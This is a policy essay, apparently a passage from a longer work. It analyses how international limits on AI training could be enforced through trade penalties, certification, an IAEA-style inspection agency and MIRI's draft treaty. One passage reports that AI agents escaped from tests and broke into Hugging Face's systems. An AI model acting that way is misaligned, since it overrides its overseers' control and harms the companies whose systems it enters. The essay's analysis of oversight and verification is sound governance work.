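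In an invented example, eleven identical countries trade with each other. Each country loses 4 by complying with a treaty, after subtracting what it gains from its own restraint. A ban on trade between members and outsiders also makes every country lose 1 for each country it can no longer trade with.

| Other countries already in | Cost of joining | Cost of joining if a fund pays for compliance | Cost of staying out |
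|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Without a fund, the tipping point is seven other members, above which joining is cheaper than staying out. Once all eleven countries are in, one that left would save 4 in compliance costs but lose trade worth 10, which makes the treaty self-enforcing. A fund that pays for compliance lowers the tipping point to five.

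By the same arithmetic, every country can end up staying out, because the first to join would pay 14. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude that linking trade to a shared global benefit produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others do. The founders therefore have to bring in enough trade at the start, as the Montreal Protocol did with its major producers.

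Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett thinks they were, because the ban would protect them from leakage. A member that closed its own CFC factories had little reason to let foreign factories take its customers.

Other conditions were unusually favourable too. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, affordable substitutes existed, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits outweighed the costs for most countries and justified some influential states acting alone. An AI company barred from training a larger model has no obvious replacement to sell, and governments disagree about how dangerous the larger model would be.

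### Cheating inside the treaty

A ban on trade with outsiders doesn't penalize members that break the rules, so the Montreal Protocol also has a non-compliance procedure. A committee of ten member states examines the case and reports to the meeting of all parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the member's rights under the treaty, including trading rights.

The hardest known case involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Global production should have ended by 2010, but in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and private investigators reported that Chinese foam makers were using the chemical. The other parties imposed no trade penalties, but China tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

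This worked for the ozone layer, which could tolerate a few years of extra emissions, but an AI limit could not rely on such slow detection if breakout takes a year. Foreign instruments could also detect CFC-11 because it drifted across borders, whereas a hidden training run releases nothing comparable into the air.

### How large a penalty must be

Nordhaus used his climate club model to test how strong a trade penalty has to be. Each country suffers only part of the damage from its own emissions, so it has too little reason to cut them. In the simplest version of the model, a country acting alone chooses a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage from a ton of emissions. With ten equal countries, each would choose a tenth of the efficient price.

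Cooperation without external penalties is only slightly better than countries acting alone. Two countries gain if each counts the damage to the other as well as to itself. But as more countries join, the agreed carbon price rises further above what any of them would choose alone, and the incentive to leave grows. With identical countries, Nordhaus finds that only groups of two or three are stable.

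The proposed club would require a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus finds that a relatively low tariff would bring in most countries if the required price is at most $50 a ton. Peterson, summarizing the results in *Climate Club*, puts the tariff at 4 percent.

A rough calculation shows why an AI limit might need much more. If a country's exports to the club equal 20 percent of its output, a 4 percent tariff costs it at most 0.8 percent of output (0.04 × 0.20). More generally, a tariff can make joining worthwhile only if

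tariff rate > cost of compliance ÷ exports to the club,

with both amounts measured as shares of output. If compliance costs 1 percent of output, the tariff must exceed 5 percent. If a government expects forbidden AI to add 10 percent to its output, the tariff must exceed 50 percent. No tariff would deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

Threats of larger penalties are also less credible, because such penalties usually hurt the countries imposing them. Barrett discusses the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose penalty depended on the violator's cooperation. A country that emitted 100 tons too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period, but it could negotiate a looser limit for that period or miss the target again.

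The World Trade Organization (WTO) instead lets the injured country retaliate. After the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost the WTO case over them, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003.

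### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of firms or individual AI projects. The organization would check whether a country's regulations meet international standards and whether its government enforces them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

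The idea comes from bodies that already assess national regulators: the International Civil Aviation Organization for air travel, the International Maritime Organization for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for rules against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes all three as more intrusive than self-reporting, because the bodies check whether governments have adopted good rules and sometimes whether governments enforce them.

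A few major countries could start the system. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* would require countries seeking certification to commit to banning the relevant imports from uncertified countries. Certification could also require a similar ban on exporting AI inputs. Each newly certified country would therefore add to the pressure on those outside, as under the Montreal Protocol.

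*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes two levels of enforcement. At the basic level, each government decides whether to restrict trade with an uncertified country. At the strong level, a government must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments normally need to act together to impose a penalty, but these laws would impose it by default unless governments acted together to avoid it.

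Strong enforcement would make the threat more believable, but would also give the certifying body a great deal of power. It could close many markets to a country at once by withdrawing a certificate, without needing police or troops. Members would have to settle who appoints the assessors and where a country can appeal. Barrett warns that countries that see a penalty as unfair may start a trade war instead of complying.

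The import ban is also hard to apply. The Montreal Protocol was originally meant to cover products made with CFCs but not containing them, and experts found this unworkable. With AI, similarly, customs officers can identify a robot with an AI system inside, but they can't tell whether a shirt's designer used AI. Governments could more easily block access to AI services from uncertified countries, or charge a uniform tariff on all goods, as Nordhaus suggests, which wouldn't require them to trace how the goods were made.

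Certification also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues think needs different rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that much of the regulation in these areas is unpublished. A certified government could therefore carry out a forbidden training run in a military data centre. To enforce a compute threshold, the certifier would have to cover military chips too, or leave them to the mutual inspections described above.

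A country's laws are easier to assess than its enforcement of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already uses public searches to grade countries on matters such as cross-border enforcement and market access for AI services. A body whose verdict could close markets to a country would need to visit its regulators and test whether they catch violations.

### What the money-laundering blacklist achieves

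FATF comes closest to showing how certification might work in practice. It is a 65-person body in Paris, according to Lawfare, and its recommendations are not binding. Teams of experts review each country's laws, visit the country and publish a report. FATF then lists countries with serious weaknesses. It asks governments to take countermeasures only against the worst cases, and since the present system began in 2010 these have been Iran and North Korea. A milder "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses.

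The usual explanation for FATF's influence is that its lists scare off investors. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks and investors can learn from a credible rating how risky a country is. They may then restrict its access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply. Most countries have committed to FATF's standards, including many that were reluctant at first.

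But listed countries may not suffer the financial harm they fear. Statistical tests show no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks have many competing lists to consult and can buy more detailed information about individual customers. Governments seem to change their laws partly because they believe listing will hurt them.

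That is good evidence that a blacklist can change laws, but weaker evidence that it changes what people do, because many governments adopt the standards without making sure that banks apply them. An AI regime could fail in the same way if countries could earn certificates by writing a compute threshold into law without looking for hidden chips.

Critics also object to the burden on poor countries. FATF has only 37 members, but its standards apply almost everywhere, and the countries on its lists are mostly developing ones. A small finance ministry must rewrite laws, train bank supervisors and prepare for reviews based on a handbook of nearly 200 pages. It may need its few specialists for more urgent work. If listing does little financial damage, the complaint about lost investment is weaker, but these countries still have to do the work of complying.

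An AI certifier could reduce this burden by exempting countries with no large data centres from most of the review. It could also pay for inspectors and regulators in poorer countries, as the Multilateral Fund paid for the switch from CFCs.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group, led by the United States and its allies, that would give countries a more direct reason to join. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep outsiders from undermining either commitment. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

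Members would write common safety standards into their own laws. International experts would check compliance, governments would assess each other, and powerful members could use their own intelligence services. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing advanced chips and software. O'Keefe considers this more realistic than an international regulator with direct authority over companies, since governments do not yet trust anyone with that job.

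The benefits could include subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive these benefits to help design the programme from the start. Otherwise, they might see the group as much like the supplier cartels that developing countries already complain about.

The form of the benefits matters for enforcement. A country that receives chips can leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe warns that poorly designed sharing could help a country defect in this way. Access to a model in another member's data centre is safer because the provider can cut it off, but it leaves the recipient dependent on that provider. Cash avoids both problems, although a government that plans to defect can save it or spend it on chips.

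### A small host state

A small state that invites foreign data centres is probably the easiest case for all these designs. It cannot make its own chips, and its data centres need customers abroad. If members refuse to supply it with chips and block AI services hosted in the country, developers have much less reason to go there.

The penalty works only if no other supplier steps in and the country still has a worthwhile alternative, such as chips for monitored data centres. Two American think tanks have recommended something close to this for US export policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours sorting countries into tiers and using chips to strike deals with states that might side with either great power. It warns that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) supports secure data centres in the United Arab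 Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

For an AI limit, the safeguards would have to uphold the common threshold rather than protect the American lead. A country that met them could keep buying chips even if it refused to join, just as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-members from trade penalties if they complied with its rules. This would help a government that accepts the limit but doesn't want to join an American-led group.

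### A great power outside

Excluding a great power is much harder. In the tipping example, every country is the same size, but if one outsider accounts for half of the world's trade, members lose about as much from a trade ban as the outsider does. The United States pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because it worried about losing industry to countries without emissions limits.

If the United States stayed outside an AI limit, other countries would have to give up many of the leading AI services and chip designs. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold machines and manufacturing, but Taiwan depends on American support for its security. If China stayed outside, members could deny it their best chips but would risk losing its market and rare earths. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China became a member.

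The steel dispute shows that even the United States sometimes gives way to a trade threat. But the tariffs protected just one industry, and the United States took more than a year and a half to drop them. A great power that left an AI agreement would keep its existing chips throughout such a dispute. If its breakout time were twelve months, it could finish the forbidden work before the pressure had any effect.

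## An inspection agency on the model of the IAEA

A government asked to cut off trade with an accused country will want to know whether the accusation is true. In nuclear matters, it can turn to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that would do some of the same work for AI.

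### What the agency may do

Nearly every country that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons has signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each government declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and admits inspectors to the declared plants. The inspectors aim to promptly detect any diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

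Whether detection is timely depends on the breakout time discussed earlier, which here is how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. Separated plutonium might take only weeks, so the agency schedules inspections with the aim of noticing a loss within a month. It allows three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors check the accounts much as ABACC does, but the recorded and physical stocks never match exactly. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also relies on cameras and seals, which can show that someone has moved material even when measurements of the stock can't.

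None of this helps if a government has a second, undeclared plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 countries now apply. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, which can last for years.

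The Protocol is voluntary. Saudi Arabia has not signed it, and a US–Saudi inspection text that the board approved in November 2026 allows short-notice visits only at declared sites. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reports that inspectors would have to give two hours' notice if they were already at the site and 24 hours otherwise. Without the Protocol, the agency can still request a special inspection of an undeclared place if it finds a government's information inadequate, but it has rarely done so and can't force its way in.

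### From a finding to a penalty

The IAEA exchanges information, inspects declared sites and, in most countries, can carry out a limited form of challenge inspection. If inspectors report a violation, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors decides by majority vote whether the country has broken its agreement. The board can suspend technical assistance and must report the case to the UN Security Council, which has heavier enforcement powers.

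Only the Security Council can authorise force or order all UN members to impose sanctions. Either decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The IAEA can shorten the time to detect a breakout, but the time to respond depends on governments that may not want to respond.

North Korea shows how large the gap can be. It let inspectors in in 1992 and said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

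The board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, opposed them. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until after that test, more than thirteen years after the IAEA requested a special inspection, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

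### Iran and the reversed veto

Detection led to a much stronger response in Iran's case, though a slow one. An exile group revealed undeclared nuclear sites there in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. In 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany to limit enrichment, give up most of its enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that this would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

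The negotiators had to decide what would happen if Iran cheated after the Council lifted its sanctions. Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore them, so the negotiators made the sanctions return by default, under a procedure known as snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and no government could use a veto to protect Iran.

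Snapback required no change to the UN Charter because Russia and China had agreed to it in advance, for one country and a known list of penalties. It applies the penalty by default, as does the strong form of certification described earlier.

The United States was the first government to leave the agreement, when Donald Trump withdrew in 2018 and brought back American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but an inspection agency can't make the other side honour a deal. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so when it left.

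By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This was enough, by the IAEA's measure, for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel started bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

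Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in late August. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the procedure was due to expire. Russia and China called the sanctions' return invalid and refused to recognise it. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

Snapback got around the veto as designed, but it was less effective as a penalty, because it came six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and two great powers would not apply it. The bombing did much more damage to Iran's plants, but it left the IAEA unable to say where the enriched uranium was. Supporters of the strikes can reply that Iran has still not tested a bomb, whereas North Korea, which nobody bombed and which could devastate Seoul in retaliation, has tested six.

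### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The current proposal for an AI institution comes from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, who launched it at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. It followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

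1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

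The president of the European Commission signed at the launch, as did leaders or ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and Singapore. Nine more countries soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, and by November Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* put the total at more than 30. The United States and China have not signed. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), Trump told the General Assembly the day after the launch that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

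UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the Call and repeated its request for an institution, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). A few days earlier, he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats (Asianet Newsable, 2026). On the day of the launch, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control. The panel gathers evidence for governments and has no right to inspect anyone. It described the Hugging Face break-in as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet", according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

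The Call contains no AI limit and no penalty. An institution that "convenes states" when a model crosses a threshold would start a discussion, much as a report from the IAEA's board does. The Call's thresholds are based on capability, which nobody can yet predict reliably before training, so states might not meet until a dangerous model already exists. A compute threshold would let inspectors intervene during training. Testing before release can also come too late, since the summer's break-ins happened during tests of unreleased systems.

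The follow-up has focused on the easier requests. Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October, and Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries attended. Experts from interested governments are to discuss possible international mechanisms next. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses.

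On 9 November France brought together a smaller group of governments and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, for a separate Paris call. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The General Assembly is due to discuss AI informally on 15 December, ahead of a second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The first, in Geneva in July 2026, included all 193 UN members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

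### What takes the place of uranium

An inspection agency needs something to count. The IAEA counts fissile material, which is hard to make and which every nuclear bomb requires. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI.

The IAEA's method can be applied quite directly to chips. If training runs of 10^24 FLOP are forbidden, the significant quantity is about 11,700 chip-days on H100s, on the assumptions used earlier. A government that diverted 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to finish the run, and one that diverted 100 would need 117. Inspectors who counted the chips once a month could therefore discover a diversion of up to 390 chips before the run was complete. If governments then needed another month to respond, the largest diversion they could stop would be about 195 chips. To stop larger diversions, inspectors would have to come more often or monitor the chips continuously.

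The comparison is imperfect. The IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold is based on the physics of a bomb and has held for decades, whereas an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improved. An unexplained stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself because few civilian activities need it. A thousand H100s have many lawful uses, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips are computing, using the methods described earlier.

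Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in the finished product. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so detecting a diversion of that material is useful even after a state has built its first bomb. A trained model can be copied onto ordinary storage and sent anywhere, and no inspector can account for the copies. In this respect, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since they are the machines that make the dangerous product.

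Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and release the most advanced models, in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both may be right, because an agency might be able to stop a company from training a forbidden model but be unable to stop the model from spreading once a copy got out.

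Regroup Playbook prefers aviation as a model because nuclear technology was first developed in secret, while AI is already part of daily life. The UN's aviation agency sets standards that governments apply through their own laws, and countries study each other's accidents and near misses. This suits Wong's incident reports well. But airlines don't gain from crashes, so they share regulators' interest in preventing them. A government that secretly trains a forbidden model expects to gain from it, so an agency that relied on voluntary reports would never learn about the training.

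### Without the United States and China

The IAEA also had the support of both superpowers, which wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. It mainly inspects those other countries. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency without the United States and China would also mainly inspect other countries, but those two are the most likely to break a limit on AI.

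Such an agency could still be useful. The launch signatories include the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, where foreign companies use or trade large numbers of chips, and the Netherlands, the only source of EUV machines. If they opened their data centres to the agency's inspectors and sold only to buyers that did the same, developers would have fewer places to escape a limit. Inspectors would also gain experience before a larger agreement needed them.

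Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. He wants every country to close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The Call's signatories include several rich countries, so together they could put real pressure on an American company that wants to sell to their customers. Closing markets would not affect a model trained for the US or Chinese military.

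If the United States and China joined, the agency could not usefully report either of them to the Security Council, because each could veto any action against itself. They could in principle accept a snapback rule, under which sanctions against them would take effect unless the Council voted otherwise. Iran became subject to such a rule when it was already under sanctions and wanted relief. Neither the United States nor China is in that position, and the Council could not make either of them comply.

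### What an agency adds to mutual inspection

The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres without an agency. But other countries would then learn of a violation from one rival's accusation and the other's denial, as they did when the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. They would have more reason to believe a finding from an agency with staff from many countries, and therefore more reason to join in penalties.

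An inspection agency's findings cannot force anyone to act, or stop anyone from acting. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and the agency turned out to be right.

An agency's neutrality also depends on who runs it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms for Saudi Arabia "very satisfactory" even though they leave out the Additional Protocol. He is a candidate for UN secretary-general, and The Times of Israel points out that he needs the support or acquiescence of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, which negotiated the deal. This doesn't show that he misjudged the terms, since he cannot make Saudi Arabia sign the Protocol. But governments would trust an AI agency more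 if its head were barred from seeking another post that depended on the states it inspects.

An agency also gives smaller states some say in a limit that binds them. They can sit on its board, vote on its findings and supply inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could provide the verification that AI arms control will need. The United States and China might both accept inspectors from a middle power even though neither would accept the other's, but China may have doubts about Australia because it is a close American ally.

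Wider participation makes secrets more likely to leak. In mutual inspection, each side has to watch only one rival's inspectors. An agency's staff might include nationals of dozens of countries, any of whom could take home what they learned about a company's chips or models. The IAEA lets a government reject individual inspectors, which reduces the risk but also lets a government that is hiding something keep out the most experienced ones, as Iran did in 2023.

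## A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge, which avoids the problem of an AI agency that lacks them. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, is the most fully drafted proposal for limiting AI, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

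The draft treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows which training run would produce ASI, the draft also forbids the steps towards it. Members would have to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

### What members would give up

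The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is strict by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about three times that much compute. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed the threshold by mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers of new models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors all their code and data and use only approved techniques.

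Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. After that, nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and approval, and even a broken chip would count until inspectors certified its destruction. The governing council could also cap yearly chip production to keep any member from stockpiling chips that would shorten its breakout time.

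In an appendix, Scher and colleagues group existing clusters by size and set a target time for finding each group, starting with the largest. Each target is close to the time the smallest clusters in the group would need for a forbidden run.

| Clusters larger than | Target for registering them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
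| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Bigger clusters in each group could finish a forbidden run before the target date for finding them. Fifty H100s would need about eight months, so they could finish more than a year before their two-year target. That target also conflicts with the 120 days in the main text.

Smuggled chips make the search harder. The authors guess that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Intelligence agencies could probably spot a cluster that large, but the authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

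### Who would hold the powers

A two-member Executive Council and a technical body below it would run the agreement. The technical body would manage the monitoring under a director-general whom the council appoints and can dismiss. The eight enforcement powers listed earlier would be divided as follows.

| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Exchange information | Every member reports to the technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
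| Refuse supplies | The technical body approves transfers of chips; transfers of chipmaking machines need the council's consensus |
| Inspect declared sites | Inspectors coordinated by the technical body; American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs |
| Make challenge inspections | The council decides by consensus |
| Impose penalties | The council can order a violator to give up chips, or call for sanctions that each member then imposes itself |
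| Bind a state that objects | The council can bind every member except those with a seat on it |
| Sabotage or use force | Each state decides for itself, and the council reviews the action afterwards |
| Own the facilities | No common body; existing owners keep their chips |

The consensus rule lets the United States or China block action against itself, because an accused council member does not have to abstain. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China and requested a challenge inspection, China could block both the inspection and any finding that it had broken the agreement. The two countries would therefore rely on inspecting each other's declared sites, supplemented by their own intelligence services. Any other member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year.

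Force is the gravest of the eight powers and the one the draft leaves most to individual members. A member with credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence, or is about to, could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Unless time was short, it would have to try sanctions and other measures first. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto any criticism of their own attacks.

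Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such action anyway, and that stating the conditions makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse. That is reasonable among members, who have agreed to the provision, but the provision also covers countries that have not joined. If such a country trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, members would presume it was seeking superintelligence and could treat its data centre as a target. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article covers defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Members also cannot waive the rights of a country that never joined.

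A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, under supervision, and afterwards it would still be subject to force if it pursued superintelligence. A great power would be unlikely to dismantle its chip industry on its way out, and could instead expel the inspectors and keep everything. The paper acknowledges this problem and mentions stronger safeguards that it leaves out of the draft treaty, such as switches with which the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's clusters, or data centres in third countries that could seize them.

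### How two countries might bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to follow if the United States and China lead. In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China, or both for trade and technology. If both powers wanted such a country to join, it could not easily turn to one for support against the other.

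Membership would also have direct benefits. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, while non-parties would normally get no chips. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work. Poorer countries could get technical help, and the council's members would pay the regular budget, so small states would not have to pay for worldwide monitoring. Countries that stayed out could lose access to members' markets for their AI services, as under the certification schemes described earlier, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

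The United States and China would still need cooperation from the other governments at the chokepoints in chip production. Taiwan is the most awkward case. The draft suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would not require China to treat Taiwan as a state.

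The MIRI team acknowledges that researchers might move to holdout countries, members might secretly move forbidden projects there, and companies free of the rules might undercut those that follow them. If a holdout seemed close to success, members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race. The team still thinks partial membership could be enough, as long as the coalition controls the chips. That seems right if the holdout is a small host state, but not if it is a great power with its own chip industry.

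### Why the draft limits research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to keep the same capability out of reach of unmonitored clusters. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

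Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. Governments would have time to adjust their thresholds if progress were steady, but a jump might come without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might not need large clusters.

The draft therefore restricts research on more powerful or efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone do it abroad.

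Each government would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other member countries, track where they worked and place auditors in their companies. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to notice.

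### A small council with a long reach

The agreement's limits on research would require extensive global coordination, even with only two votes at the top and national police doing much of the enforcement. A standing body would decide what scientists in every member country may study, and the director-general's thirty-day emergency powers would cover those decisions too. Counting chips, by contrast, mainly affects a few companies and does not restrict what a university may teach.

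Dropping the research limits might not make the treaty much less intrusive, however. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to achieve the same protection, and could end up watching every powerful chip. A government that rejects both research limits and such close monitoring has to accept that the protection will weaken within a few years. This might be acceptable for a short pause, but Scher and colleagues want one that could last decades.

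Restricting research would also face legal challenges. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, but American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. Governments could start more gently by withdrawing funding, as the United States did in 2014 for some research that makes viruses more dangerous. Withdrawing funding would affect AI research much less, because private companies pay for most of the leading work.

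Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and admit that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. They expect the present course to be worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give the few people who controlled it unrivalled power. This comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

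### Why either leader would sign

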